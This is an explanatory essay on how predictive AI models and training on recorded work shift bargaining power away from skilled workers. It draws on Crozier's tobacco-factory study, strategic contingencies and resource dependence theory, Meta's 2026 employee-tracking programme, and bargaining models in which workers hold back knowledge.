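# How AI-driven predictability shifts bargaining power over organizational decisions

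## Why does holding unpredictable knowledge give someone power?

Some people in an organization get their way, whatever their rank, because their colleagues cannot manage without them. Often their colleagues depend on their knowledge, such as which customer will pay late, why a batch keeps failing, or when a machine is about to stop. This gives them bargaining power, the ability to get a better share or a larger say because the other side would lose by going without them. Machine-learning models, which find patterns in records of past cases and use them to estimate new ones, can now supply a good deal of such knowledge. If they do, the people who used to supply it should have less bargaining power. This reasoning is much older than the technology, and a large part of it comes from research on the French tobacco industry of the 1950s.

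### The maintenance workers of the tobacco monopoly

The French sociologist Michel Crozier began surveying the state's tobacco factories in 1956, according to Musselin's *Michel Crozier* (2024). *Les ateliers du Monopole industriel*, a teaching case drawn from his fieldwork, describes thirty plants where rules governed almost everything. Production norms set output, and seniority determined who worked where. A vacant post went to the most senior volunteer or, if nobody volunteered, to the most junior person in the workshop, who had to take it. Nobody could lose their job. Each workshop had between 60 and 120 production workers, most of them women with few formal qualifications. A shop head kept the accounts, managed supplies and reassigned workers according to the rules.

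The rules for what happened after a machine stopped were hard on the workers. If the stoppage lasted less than an hour and a half, the workers on that machine had to make up the lost output. If it lasted longer, they went to an annex to do duller, worse-paid work, or to other machines in order of seniority. But no rule could settle when a machine would stop or how long the repair would take. That depended on about a dozen skilled maintenance workers per workshop, who had passed difficult trade tests and each had sole charge of three machines. They answered to the plant's technical engineer, so the shop head couldn't give them orders or send for someone else.

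The survey answers show how this affected relations on the shop floor. Only 33% of production workers said that the maintenance workers did their best to repair machines quickly, and 45% thought they had too little to do. Yet 84% said they got on well with their own maintenance worker, while only 52% thought that relations between the two groups were generally good. The gap may reflect caution about criticizing someone they depended on. The maintenance workers regarded the production workers as "their" subordinates and often intervened in their work. Nearly half of them called the shop heads incompetent. A third of the shop heads said the same of the maintenance workers, another third refused to answer, and only 17% were willing to say that the maintenance workers interfered with their authority.

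This evidence describes attitudes rather than the outcomes of disputes. The maintenance workers also held the leading posts in the two unions that three-quarters of the production workers belonged to, which was a separate source of influence. Still, the organization chart doesn't explain why people with no authority over production behaved as though they had it.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, Crozier argued that whoever controls a "source of uncertainty", something others depend on and cannot foresee or control, has power over everyone whose situation it affects. He added that the rarer such sources are, the more power they give. Subordinates have nothing to bargain with if rules settle everything they do, but in practice rules never settle everything. French public employees knew they could paralyse an office by following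 every regulation to the letter, which reminded management how much it relied on cooperation that no regulation could specify.

Crozier wrote that experts keep their strong position only "as long as their own task cannot be rationalized". Training a model on years of repair records is an attempt to rationalize exactly that sort of task, which makes his condition more important than it may have seemed in 1964.

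### From one factory to a theory of departments

One case study cannot show that uncertainty gave the maintenance workers their power, because they differed from everyone else in the workshop in several ways. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), David Hickson recalls finding Crozier's idea in a textbook footnote before Crozier's book was out, and suggesting to colleagues at the University of Alberta that they develop and test it. This led to the strategic contingencies theory, which *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) framed as a theory about departments rather than individual bosses.

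A strategic contingency, in the definition that Crawford (1997), in *Information As a Strategic Contingency*, quotes from the 1971 paper, is a requirement of one department's activities that another department's activities affect. Production needs running machines; maintenance affects whether they run. How much power the maintenance department gets from this depends on a combination of conditions:

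- **Coping with uncertainty.** The department must deal with the unpredictable on behalf of others. Merely facing uncertainty earns nothing. A sales office with wildly swinging orders gains influence if it smooths them out before they reach the factory.
- **Substitutability.** This is how easily someone else, or a machine, can do what the department does. If outside lawyers can do all the work of the in-house legal staff at an acceptable price, the in-house staff will not be powerful.
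- **Centrality.** The department's work must be tied into everyone else's. Researchers usually split this into pervasiveness (how many other departments it touches) and immediacy (how soon the organization would suffer if the work stopped).

The tobacco maintenance workers scored well on every count because they dealt with the breakdowns, nobody else could, and output on the affected machine stopped immediately if they didn't.

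For their test, published in 1974, the Alberta researchers chose small breweries and then packaging factories because they all had the same, easily understood departments. They studied four departments in each of seven firms, 28 in all. According to the summary in *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department* (Lucas, 1983), coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by immediacy, being hard to replace, and pervasiveness. Coping alone was not enough, and the powerful departments tended to have high or moderate scores on more than one condition. Production was the most powerful department and accounting the least.

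Twenty-eight departments in two industries are a small base for a general theory, so a later test by Irit Cohen and Ran Lachman (1988) is useful. They studied 27 units in nine Israeli health clinics, which were small, simply structured, and staffed by both professionals and non-professionals. Coping with uncertainty was again associated with power, as was pervasiveness. But after Cohen and Lachman controlled for these two factors, being hard to replace had no significant effect.

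That result matters here because the most obvious argument about AI is that people lose power when a machine can do their work. Other studies disagree about whether being hard to replace gives a department power. Crawford surveyed the library directors of 416 American liberal arts colleges and found that perceived changes in a library's power closely tracked perceived changes in its centrality, and were almost unrelated to whether others could take over its functions. Lucas, however, found in 40 manufacturing plants that the departments managers considered hard to replace were also the ones they considered powerful, though when he analyzed all the conditions together, this held mainly for accounting and engineering.

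A model could also weaken an expert by taking over some of the coping, which is the condition with the best evidence. Lucas measured coping by asking managers how much a department helped theirs by reducing variation in what came in, reducing variation in what went out, and forewarning them of problems. Forewarning is a form of prediction, so a model that predicts next week's breakdowns does part of the coping, whether or not anyone can replace the people who do the rest. The clinic result therefore weakens the case less than it first appears to.

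Lucas expected the computing department to be powerful because every new system made other departments depend on it, but the managers he asked ranked it last of five. They gave it 3.43 on a seven-point scale of power, against 5.70 for production. They credited it with helping them cope with uncertainty in general, but they also saw its work as routine, fairly easy to replace and poorly connected to the rest of the plant. *Organizational power and the information services department*, a re-examination that followed basically the same procedures, produced similar results. Lucas suggested that the theory had left out how close a department stands to the organization's main mission, and that managers may not have understood how much they relied on their computers. Both could be true. The finding shows that running systems that other departments depend on need not bring influence, but it does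 not settle what happens with predictive models, because the systems in question mostly processed transactions and seldom supported decisions.

As Lucas acknowledged, the plant study also could not establish what caused what, because he collected all his data at one time. Both the power scores and the coping scores came from managers' opinions, and managers may give a department they already regard as powerful more credit for coping than it deserves. Crawford's timing was better because he compared libraries' budget shares and staff numbers in 1981–82 with those in 1989–90. But his link between centrality and perceived power rests on library directors' answers to a single questionnaire.

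### Dependence

Why should coping with other people's uncertainty give anyone power in the first place? The best short answer comes from the American sociologist Richard Emerson. Power, he argued, is not something a person has. It is a property of a relation, and to say that someone "has power" means little until one adds over whom. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, put the point as an equation:

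P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can help B get, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Power here means potential influence, the amount of resistance A could overcome if A tried, so a maintenance worker who never asks for anything still has it.

Dependence runs both ways, since A usually needs something from B too. The less dependent side has the advantage, and Emerson identified four ways the weaker side can reduce it. A factory manager who depends too much on one mechanic can reduce her need for his work, say by keeping spare machines so that breakdowns do less harm. She can find another source for what he provides. She can make him value what she provides, typically by giving him status or a title. Or she can join with others to close off his alternatives, for instance by agreeing with rival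 factories not to hire him. In Emerson's terms, a model that predicts breakdowns is another source, just as a second mechanic would be.

A side's outside option is what it would get without a deal. Emerson gave the example of an employee who depends less on the present employer because they could easily take a job elsewhere. The following calculation shows how this works in a pay negotiation, using invented figures. It assumes that the two sides split the gain from agreeing equally, a common simplification in economics.

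Suppose a mechanic's work is worth 100 a day to a factory. Without him, the factory could hire an outside repair firm and keep 40 of that, and he could earn 30 elsewhere. Agreement therefore creates a gain of 100 − 40 − 30 = 30. He gets half of it, so his pay is 30 + 15 = 45. Now the factory installs a model that lets a less skilled worker handle most faults, which raises its outside option to 60. The gain from agreement falls to 10 and his pay to 35, even though he is as good at his job as before. If other factories install the same model and his best alternative drops to 20, his pay falls to 30.

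The same logic applies to influence over decisions, though nobody can measure it directly. The maintenance workers in the tobacco monopoly had total job security, and they gained mostly deference and the freedom to work as they chose.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik extended Emerson's argument from people to organizations in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. Their resource dependence theory holds that power goes to whoever supplies what others need and cannot easily get elsewhere. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) summarizes the theory as saying that a firm's environment consists of other organizations with their own interests, and that those controlling resources vital to the firm can constrain what it does.

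*Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) explains that a resource is critical if the organization could not keep going without it, even when it makes up a tiny part of the budget. Uncertainty forces a firm to act only when the firm also depends on something critical. Inside the firm, the departments best able to deal with its critical problems gain power. For example, a company's legal department will probably become more influential after massive changes in the law. Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed on the whole, though he notes that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out when a dependent organization will comply and when it will try to escape.

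### Who decides what is critical?

Critics doubt that power is a fair reward for solving problems, even though this account can make it look like one. Clegg's *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* argues that the strategic contingencies theory explains how managers gain influence within an existing power structure but does not examine the structure itself.

The tobacco factories support this complaint, because their formal organization determined who could benefit from the uncertainty of breakdowns. Breakdowns gave maintenance workers power because the rules put each of them in sole charge of three machines and barred production workers from ever moving into maintenance, and because the shop head had no authority over the maintenance workers. Under different rules, the same breakdowns and repair skills would have given them much less power.

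Departments can also influence which problems an organization treats as critical, a point Pfeffer and Salancik saw more clearly than the Alberta researchers did. In Nienhüser's account of their theory, a dominant department tries to steer which information the organization collects, so that attention goes to the problems it is good at solving. It also has little reason to publicize changes that would make it less important. A marketing department that decides what goes into the monthly report can keep the firm focused on customers long after supply has become the more serious problem.

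Others have tried to repair the theory. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, treated control over contingencies as a condition that affects how strongly coping with uncertainty and the theory's other factors translate into power. On that view, a department can cope very well with uncertainty and still gain little power if it does not control what others need. Questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities partially supported this version. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, found that a department's power came from its place in the workflow of the whole organization, which the division of labour sets. They objected to explaining power through exchanges between two departments.

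The link between uncertainty and power still holds. But predicting who loses influence requires knowing who wrote the rules for using a model and who chose what it would predict, as well as whose knowledge it has copied.

### Knowledge, authority and judgment

A few distinctions are needed before bringing models in, because "what the expert knows" covers several different things.

Some unpredictable knowledge is tacit, meaning that a person can use it but cannot fully put it into words. For example, a mechanic may hear that a bearing is about to fail but be able to tell a trainee only that it sounds wrong. Tacit knowledge protects its holder because nobody can write down an explanation the holder cannot give. Codification turns a person's knowledge into a record or model that others can use without that person. A microphone on the machine and a log of which bearings later failed might codify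 the mechanic's knowledge without his explaining anything. Knowledge that can pass to another owner in this way is alienable, while knowledge that stays with the person, such as the touch needed to fit the new bearing, is inalienable.

A decision right is the recognized right to make a given decision, and whoever has it holds formal authority. Real authority is actual control over what is decided, and it often lies with people who are better informed. Before he studied the tobacco factories, Crozier studied the Paris centre that processed postal cheques. Musselin recounts that the people who made the decisions there lacked the information they needed, and the people who had it saw no reason to pass it on. The superiors had formal authority, but much of the real authority lay with the subordinates who held the information.

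For predictive models, the most important distinction is between prediction, which estimates what will happen, and judgment, which decides how much each outcome matters. Suppose a model puts the chance that a machine will fail this week at 10%. Stopping it for a planned repair costs €1,000 and prevents the failure, while a breakdown costs €8,000. It pays to stop the machine only if the chance of failure exceeds 1,000/8,000, or 12.5%, so the machine should keep running. Now suppose the safety officer points out that a breakdown could injure somebody and argues for counting it as €20,000. At that figure, the threshold drops to 5% and the machine should stop. The forecast is still 10%, but the decision has changed because of the officer's view of how much an injury matters, which no quantity of repair records could have supplied.

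An override is a person's decision to depart from what a model recommends, as the shop head would by stopping the machine. The person may judge the situation differently, as the shop head does here, or may have information the model doesn't have, for example that the sensor has been faulty since Tuesday.

### What a predictive model should change

The hypothesis is that when a model can predict what an expert knows, the organization depends less on that expert, and the expert has less bargaining power as a result.

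The theory supports the idea that prediction can reduce this power, but only within limits. The maintenance workers knew when a machine was likely to break and how to repair it. A model that forecasts breakdowns makes them less surprising but does not replace the workers' repair skills. It might weaken the workers, since management could schedule repairs instead of depending on their cooperation during sudden breakdowns. It might also have little effect if they are still the only people who can do the repairs. Much depends on which part of their knowledge others could not do without. And if a rule still gave each maintenance worker sole charge of three machines, even a model that explained every repair step by step would not by itself allow anyone else to do the repairs.

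Models can also predict how people behave. Crozier saw unpredictable behaviour as something to bargain with. In Musselin's summary, the less dependent people are, the freer they are to be unpredictable. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work or to discipline workers, may therefore weaken even workers who have no rare expertise, by making their behaviour easier to predict.

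If experts do lose influence, someone else may gain it. The usual answer is "whoever runs the model", which in a tobacco factory with a breakdown model could mean at least three parties: the executives, the model staff and the model supplier. The executives own the system or hold the contract for it, and they decide what it will predict and who must follow it. They stand to gain a better outside option when they deal with the maintenance workers. The model staff build, maintain or interpret the organization's models. They might gain the kind of power the maintenance workers had, as the only people able to explain why last night's forecast was wrong, or they might end up like the computing departments in Lucas's plants, necessary and ignored. The model supplier is the outside company that trains a model and sets the terms on which others use it. No seniority rule or factory director has authority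 over the supplier. If the factory cannot run without the forecasts or get them elsewhere, resource dependence theory implies that part of the power the maintenance workers lose will go to this outside company.

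## How does an expert's private knowledge end up in a model?

Executives who want to depend less on a maintenance worker, and the staff or supplier building the system for them, can get at what he knows in three ways. They can bypass him by collecting records of what happened and training a model to predict it. They can record him at work and train a model to do what he does. Or they can give him an AI assistant and keep the instructions, corrections and examples he supplies while using it.

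### Learning from outcomes

Suppose the tobacco factory wants to know which machines will stop next week. The model staff build a table with one row for each machine in each past week. Each row records the measurements available when the week began, such as vibration, temperature and hours since the last repair, and whether the machine stopped that week. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The staff then test the model on weeks they left out of the training, because a model can fit old data well and still fail on new data.

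The mechanic never explains anything. The model may rely on a temperature pattern he never noticed, and it can't use the sound he listens for unless someone has installed a microphone. The factory has found another source for the same forecast, rather than codifying his knowledge in the strict sense. The mechanic can't block that source by keeping quiet.

His work still shapes the records, though, and this can make the model's estimates badly wrong. In an invented example, the records cover 200 machine-weeks with high vibration. The mechanic inspects every machine and repairs the 150 that worry him before they can fail. Of the 50 he leaves alone, 5 stop. If he had left the other 150 alone too, 45 of them would have stopped, so the true risk of ignoring high vibration is 50 in 200, or 25%. But the records show only 5 stops in 200 rows, so a model trained on them will estimate the risk at 2.5%.

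In the earlier example, stopping a machine was worthwhile once its risk of failure passed 12.5%. Going by the model's estimate, the factory would leave all 200 running. Dropping the repaired machines from the table doesn't fix this, because the remaining 50 are the ones the mechanic thought were safe, and their failure rate was 10%, still below the threshold. To learn the true risk, the model staff would have to deliberately leave some worrying machines unrepaired, or get the mechanic to write down what he found inside each one. The same problem arises with a credit manager's knowledge of late payers, because the firm only knows who paid late among the customers she accepted.

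This route needs less from the expert than copying him would. But a low forecast doesn't prove to a manager that the mechanic is unnecessary, since it may be low because of the mechanic's work.

### Imitating recorded work

In many jobs the skill lies in what the person does or says, and a forecast would be of little use. To capture this kind of skill, an organization can record the work and train a model to produce what a skilled worker would have.

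*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes how experts' knowledge usually ends up in a customer service model. An AI company starts with a general language model that it or someone else has already trained on internet text, books and code. It then obtains call transcripts and chat logs from the client whose customers the model will serve, and often asks for recordings of the client's top performers. Finally, it fine-tunes the model, continuing its training on this narrower material until the model learns the client's products, policies and ways of talking to customers. The transcripts are often labelled with the length of the call and whether a recognized top performer handled it, so the training can favour top performers' habits.

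Recordings can capture tacit knowledge because they show what people did. A good support agent may not know why she asks for the invoice number before she apologizes, but if she does it in thousands of recorded conversations, a model can learn to do it too.

Employers already have much of the data needed to train such a model. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of US firms said they monitored their workers in some way and 75% said they collected data from this monitoring. Of the firms that collected data, 90% gave workers no way to opt out. Most of these firms presumably began recording for supervision or security, but they can use the same data for training.

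The best evidence on what happens next comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. During live chats, an AI assistant suggested replies that agents could use, change or ignore. Because the company gave agents access at different times, the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Access raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved most, in both speed and quality. The most experienced and most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

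Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, regard this as the clearest demonstration that skilled workers' know-how can become an organizational resource. The pattern of gains fits that reading, since an assistant that had learned from successful agents' conversations would have much more to offer beginners than those agents. A fluent language model might help beginners even without copying anyone. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that once less skilled agents had the assistant, they began to write more like their skilled colleagues, which is harder to explain by fluency alone.

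As a result, the skilled agents become easier to replace, because their employer can now get some of what they do from people it pays less. The employer shares control of the tool with the AI company that trained it.

### Meta's recording programme

Call centres had transcripts before anyone trained a model on them, but much office work leaves only the finished document, with little record of how someone produced it. In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set out to collect that record from its own staff through a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. According to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company told US employees that new software on their computers would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots.

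Meta's stated purpose was to give its models real examples of ordinary computer tasks they struggled with, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. In a separate memo, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth described a larger aim, in which AI agents would "primarily do the work" while staff directed and reviewed them. The agents would "see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time. Meta promised to use the recordings to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said in a leaked recording that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things." He wanted examples from employees rather than hired contractors because he thought Meta's staff were on average considerably smarter.

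An employee's private expertise lies more in knowing which option to choose from a dropdown menu than in operating the menu. If a model learned only how to operate menus from the recordings, employees would lose little bargaining power. Paul and Sterling, reporting for Reuters in May, found that the software was drawing on more than 200 apps and websites. One employee analyzed its log files and concluded that the software also collected code changes, web addresses and whatever people copied and pasted. She argued that this was enough to build "an AI that knows which dropdown to click", what to select and what to do next. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about her claims.

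Staff objected from the start. When one asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, which probably strengthened the opposition. Meta did not install the software in Europe, where privacy law and worker protections are stronger. By the end of May, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the programme, and the total later passed 1,800. They worried that the software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. In early June Meta made some concessions, including 30-minute pauses and the right for some staff to request an exemption, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee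 Tracking Tool* (2026). Meta also said it would store summaries of activity instead of the exact words people typed, according to heise's *After protests*.

The petition had warned of data breaches, and one soon followed. Outlook Business reported that Meta learned on 18 June that employees across the company could open the databases holding the recordings, and that its first attempt to fix the problem failed. According to an internal security notice, 45,000 tables were exposed, with data including private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, but it paused the programme. Bosworth conceded that the company had not run it to the standards in its own privacy review.

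The programme was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said it was suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it came back. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no further change as of 28 October.

Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings. The episode is therefore good evidence of what executives want from recorded work and how staff may respond, but it doesn't show whether keystrokes and screenshots can transfer an office worker's expertise. Meta is also unusual because it develops its own models, so its employees had no outside supplier to appeal to. At most firms, a supplier would receive the recordings or at least set the terms for using anything produced from them.

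Meta told staff that it would separate the recordings from information identifying who had made them, and that nobody could therefore look up or delete one person's data. This protected employees' privacy but also prevented them from withdrawing their recordings.

### Corrections that stay behind

An organization can accumulate its workers' expertise without setting out to record it. People who use an AI assistant at work have to teach it by writing instructions, fixing its drafts and showing it examples of good work, and the system usually keeps what they supply. Ekelhart and colleagues call this expertise capture, which they define as the absorption of workers' knowledge and judgment into AI resources that the organization controls. Their definition requires that the worker contribute some judgment, that the contribution persist in a form the system can use, and that the organization still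 control it after the worker stops taking part.

They follow a single correction by a customer-support worker. The assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer in financial difficulty, and the worker replaces it with an approved hardship exception, such as a waived late fee. The correction then goes through five stages.

1. **Log entry.** The system stores the draft and the corrected reply, with a note of who made the change. The company can still find the entry and delete it, although backups and other copies may survive if nobody kept track of them.
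2. **Stored example.** A quality team approves the reply as a model answer. The system converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the assistant can find it when a similar request comes in. The assistant now draws on the worker's judgment although nobody has trained anything. The example is still a separate item, but the company can trace it to her only if someone carried her name over from the log. Her rule of thumb is also mixed up with company policy and one customer's circumstances.
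3. **Preference data.** The system pairs the rejected draft with the correction and marks the correction as better. The pair joins a dataset of similar pairs from other workers. Deleting the stored example leaves this copy in place.
4. **Tuned model.** Training on the pairs changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, or those of an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to it. The correction no longer exists as an item that anyone could remove. The company may know that the worker contributed to the dataset, but it can only estimate roughly what difference she made. It can delete the whole adapter, though not her share of it.
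5. **Successor model.** The company builds its next assistant from the tuned one, for example by training it on the tuned model's answers. The successor may never have processed the original conversation, so deleting the log, the dataset or even the tuned model may not affect it.

As an expert's correction moves from a company's logs into a model's weights, it becomes harder to trace to her and harder to remove. Nothing in the weights identifies her, so tracing the correction depends on outside records. Retraining the model without her data is expensive and requires a clean copy of everyone else's. Techniques for making a trained model "unlearn" something can damage its other abilities, and it is hard to check that they worked. Ordinary data rules don't help much either. Deleting logs after ninety days does little for the worker if the company tuned a model on them in the second week.

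Ekelhart and colleagues assembled this sequence from separate lines of technical research and did not observe it in a real company. Each step is feasible, but how often firms carry a correction all the way to a successor model is unknown. The early stages are less speculative because these systems routinely store conversations and retrieve approved answers.

Even the early stages change what workers keep when they leave. Workers used to take their methods with them, in their heads and notes. The support worker still knows how to handle a customer in difficulty, but she loses the prompts and examples she built up, while her employer keeps using them. They are not hers alone, though, because the employer paid for the work and owes its customers confidentiality, and colleagues helped shape her judgment.

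Ekelhart and colleagues leave open who should own what, but argue that any settlement depends on records made at the time, showing who contributed each item, for what purpose, and which datasets and models later used it. They also suggest splitting each entry in an assistant's memory into a general lesson, which the worker could take when leaving, and the case it came from, which would stay with the employer. Whether a system can do this reliably is an open question. The employer may not be able to do it at all if the memory sits inside a supplier's product, where neither worker nor employer can list what the system has kept. Workers who understand this may decide to teach the assistant less.

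### What the copy leaves out

The support worker's correction records her decision but may not record her reason. She might have waived the fee because the customer had lost a job, because the customer had always paid on time before, or because her supervisor had relaxed the rules that month after a flood. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to associate waivers with lost jobs, since customers mention them in the conversation. If her actual reason was the relaxed rules, a test on past conversations would not reveal the mistake, because all three reasons lead to the same reply for most requests. The mistake would appear when the supervisor tightened the rules again and the model kept waiving fees.

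Models that imitate recorded work have the same weakness. If the skilled agent asks for the invoice number first because the billing system has a fault, the model may keep asking for it first after the fault is gone. A model that predicts breakdowns can also go wrong if the factory changes its tobacco supplier and the same vibration no longer indicates the same risk of breakdown.

An assistant could raise the average considerably just by handling common requests well, so the 15% gain in customer support does not show that the assistant studied had learned the reasons behind the best agents' replies. The small fall in quality among the most skilled agents might mean that its suggestions were a little worse than their own judgment, though distraction could also explain it. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, where agents had little practice,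 so the assistant had learned more than the most common cases. Very rare problems, with few or no past examples, are harder for any model.

A company can ask the support worker why she waived the fee, as long as she still works there and is willing to answer.

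## What happens to workers' bargaining position when their work trains the model?

Her willingness to answer may depend on what she loses by answering. If she explains why she waived the fee, next year's assistant will handle hardship cases better, and her employer will find it easier to manage without her. Cullen and colleagues built a formal theory of this problem and tested part of it on American workers. Their theory leaves out model suppliers and the staff who run models. In the theory, the firm's executives own the work records and any AI they train on them, so the executives run the model themselves.

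### This year's records and next year's wage

The theory has one firm, several workers and two periods, say this year and next. At the start of each year, the firm negotiates a wage with each worker separately. Each worker then chooses how much of her knowledge to use in the part of her work that the firm records, and the more she uses, the more she produces. Between the two years, the firm trains an AI on the records. If the firm and a worker can't agree on a wage next year, the firm can fill her post with the AI, perhaps operated by an unskilled person, and still get some output.

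The firm can't write a contract that requires the worker to reveal particular knowledge, because it doesn't know what she knows until it has the recordings. Neither side can commit this year to a wage for next year, so they will bargain again once the AI exists.

They split the gain from agreeing, as the factory and the mechanic did in the earlier example, except that these workers have no other job to go to. Next year's wage is then

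w = γ(θ − α)

where θ is what the worker produces when she uses everything she knows, α is what the firm could get from her post without her, and γ is her share of the gain. If α is larger than θ, the wage is zero. With equal bargaining weights, γ is one half. A worker who produces 100 therefore earns 50 if the vacant post would produce nothing. Once the AI can get 60 from the vacant post, the gain from keeping her is only 40, and she earns 20.

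In this example, the worker keeps her job and produces 100 as before. The firm gets an extra 30 because it could use the AI instead, even though it never does. This effect wouldn't show up in layoffs or output figures.

If she doesn't know what the recordings are for, she works as usual and earns 50 this year and 20 next year. Her total is 70, compared with 100 without the AI, while the firm's total rises from 100 to 130. A worker might claim compensation in this year's wage if the firm must hire her to get records it couldn't get from anyone else, but not if several colleagues do the same job.

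### When workers hold back

Now suppose the workers find out. They can keep their best methods off the record by writing thin notes, discussing hard cases in person or avoiding the monitored chat, but this makes them less productive. Suppose everyone on a team of identical workers does this, and each worker's output this year falls from 100 to 70. An AI trained on the thinner records could produce only 20 in a vacant post, so next year's wage is (100 − 20) / 2 = 40 instead of 20. If one worker stopped hiding her methods, the firm could train the better AI and her wage next year would fall by 20. Hiding is worthwhile for her as long as she minds the trouble less than losing that 20.

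The firm anticipates this and pays each worker 35 this year, half of 70. Over the two years, each worker gets 35 + 40 = 75, and the firm makes 35 + 60 = 95 per worker. Without the AI, each side would have had 100. Hiding therefore recovers only 5 of the 30 each worker would otherwise have lost, and leaves the firm with a loss of 5 per worker instead of a gain of 30.

Cullen and colleagues prove a more extreme version, in which everyone contributes nothing in the first period if hiding is free and can be total, and the AI would never outperform the workers. The AI then has nothing to learn from, so the firm and every worker are strictly worse off than if the technology didn't exist. Workers in real workplaces won't go that far, since managers notice people who contribute nothing, but the milder loss in the example requires only that hiding be easy.

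The firm might therefore do better by promising never to train on the records, but that promise is hard to believe. If the workers trusted it and shared everything, the executives could break it and cut next year's wage bill by 30 per worker.

How much a worker gains by hiding also depends on her colleagues. If they have already shown the firm everything, the AI can get 60 from her post whatever she does, so hiding gains her nothing. The same team could therefore settle into general sharing or general hiding, depending on what each worker expects of the others. Hiding may also put a worker at a greater disadvantage as AI tools spread. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that withholding expertise from an assistant may mean abandoning the tool through which the organization runs the work.

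### What people do when they find out

The best test of whether people hold back is in the 30 March 2026 version of the paper, which Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes. The researchers recruited 971 participants through Prolific, a platform where people answer surveys for pay. A randomly chosen half watched a video explaining that developers can train AI on records of people's behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. The rest watched an equivalent video without this explanation. The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Among those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the control group. Those who had seen it were also significantly less willing to take future surveys at their existing rate of pay.

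These refusals are better evidence than stated intentions, because the participants gave up money and the data came from work they actually do. But survey-taking is a sideline for many of them, and turning down $10 is very different from withholding knowledge from a manager who decides on promotions. The theory also doesn't fully explain the result. Any one participant's answers are a tiny part of what a developer could buy, so refusing to sell them does almost nothing to protect that person's future earnings. Some of the refusals probably reflect resentment or concern for privacy. A quarter of the control group also turned down the money, which supports this explanation.

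The September 2025 draft used a different sample, 1,039 employed Americans also recruited through Prolific, and relied more on what people said they would do. The informed group scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share knowledge with their employer. Only one of the index's five questions showed a significant difference on its own at the 5% level. Informed workers also said more often that they would slow down, do worse work or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could easily have been chance.

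When the researchers asked whether they could use that day's answers to train AI, nearly everyone agreed, and the informed group agreed only about 3% less often. The later experiment produced a much larger gap, perhaps because its video mentioned the participants' own survey answers and the offer put a price on them.

The draft also reports that more than 80% of workers said they had know-how that their employer's documents and training materials didn't contain, in areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects. This figure may be too high, because people aren't the best judges of how much their employer depends on them.

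A small experiment compared professionals' willingness to share their expertise with AI systems and with other people. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals work through a realistic problem from their own field. Salespeople, for example, dealt with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than they could approve. Software turned each person's answers, reasoning and chats with simulated coworkers into a reusable set of instructions, and participants decided whether to release any of this material to an organization's repository. Thirty of 31 agreed when human professionals would use it, compared with 23 of 30 when AI systems would. Results were broadly similar when participants decided whether to contribute to a real repository.

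The participants who faced AI reuse also expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, yet about three-quarters of them agreed to share. Song and colleagues acknowledge that people in a paid study may be more willing to share than they would be at work. The difference in refusals between the groups is also small, at seven against one.

The people with the most valuable knowledge may react most strongly to having their work train a model. In a natural experiment on photographers whose pictures were candidates for AI training, Peukert and Abeillon found that professionals and more successful photographers responded more than amateurs. Those affected also changed how varied and novel their contributions were. If the same holds in offices, firms will lose the records of the top performers whose habits they most want to copy.

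But workers don't always hold back when they know their work trains a model. In a survey by the union CWA of US data workers, who help build AI systems for a living, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. They did the work anyway, presumably because they needed the pay.

### Who should own the records?

US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work generates, so the case in which the firm owns work records is close to the current legal position. Cullen and colleagues compare it with three alternatives. A ban would stop firms from training AI on work records. Under individual ownership, each worker could sell or refuse to sell her own records. Under collective ownership, the workers would bargain as one union over wages and records, and the firm could not use any of their records if the talks failed.

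The table continues the example. It gives next year's wage for a team of at least three identical workers who share everything this year, first with the AI that can get 60 from a vacant post and then with a better one that can get 120.

| Rule | Wage if the AI makes 60 | Wage if the AI makes 120 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm owns the records | 20 | 0 |
| Ban on training | 50 | 50 |
| Individual ownership | 20 | 0 |
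| Collective ownership | 50 | 60 |

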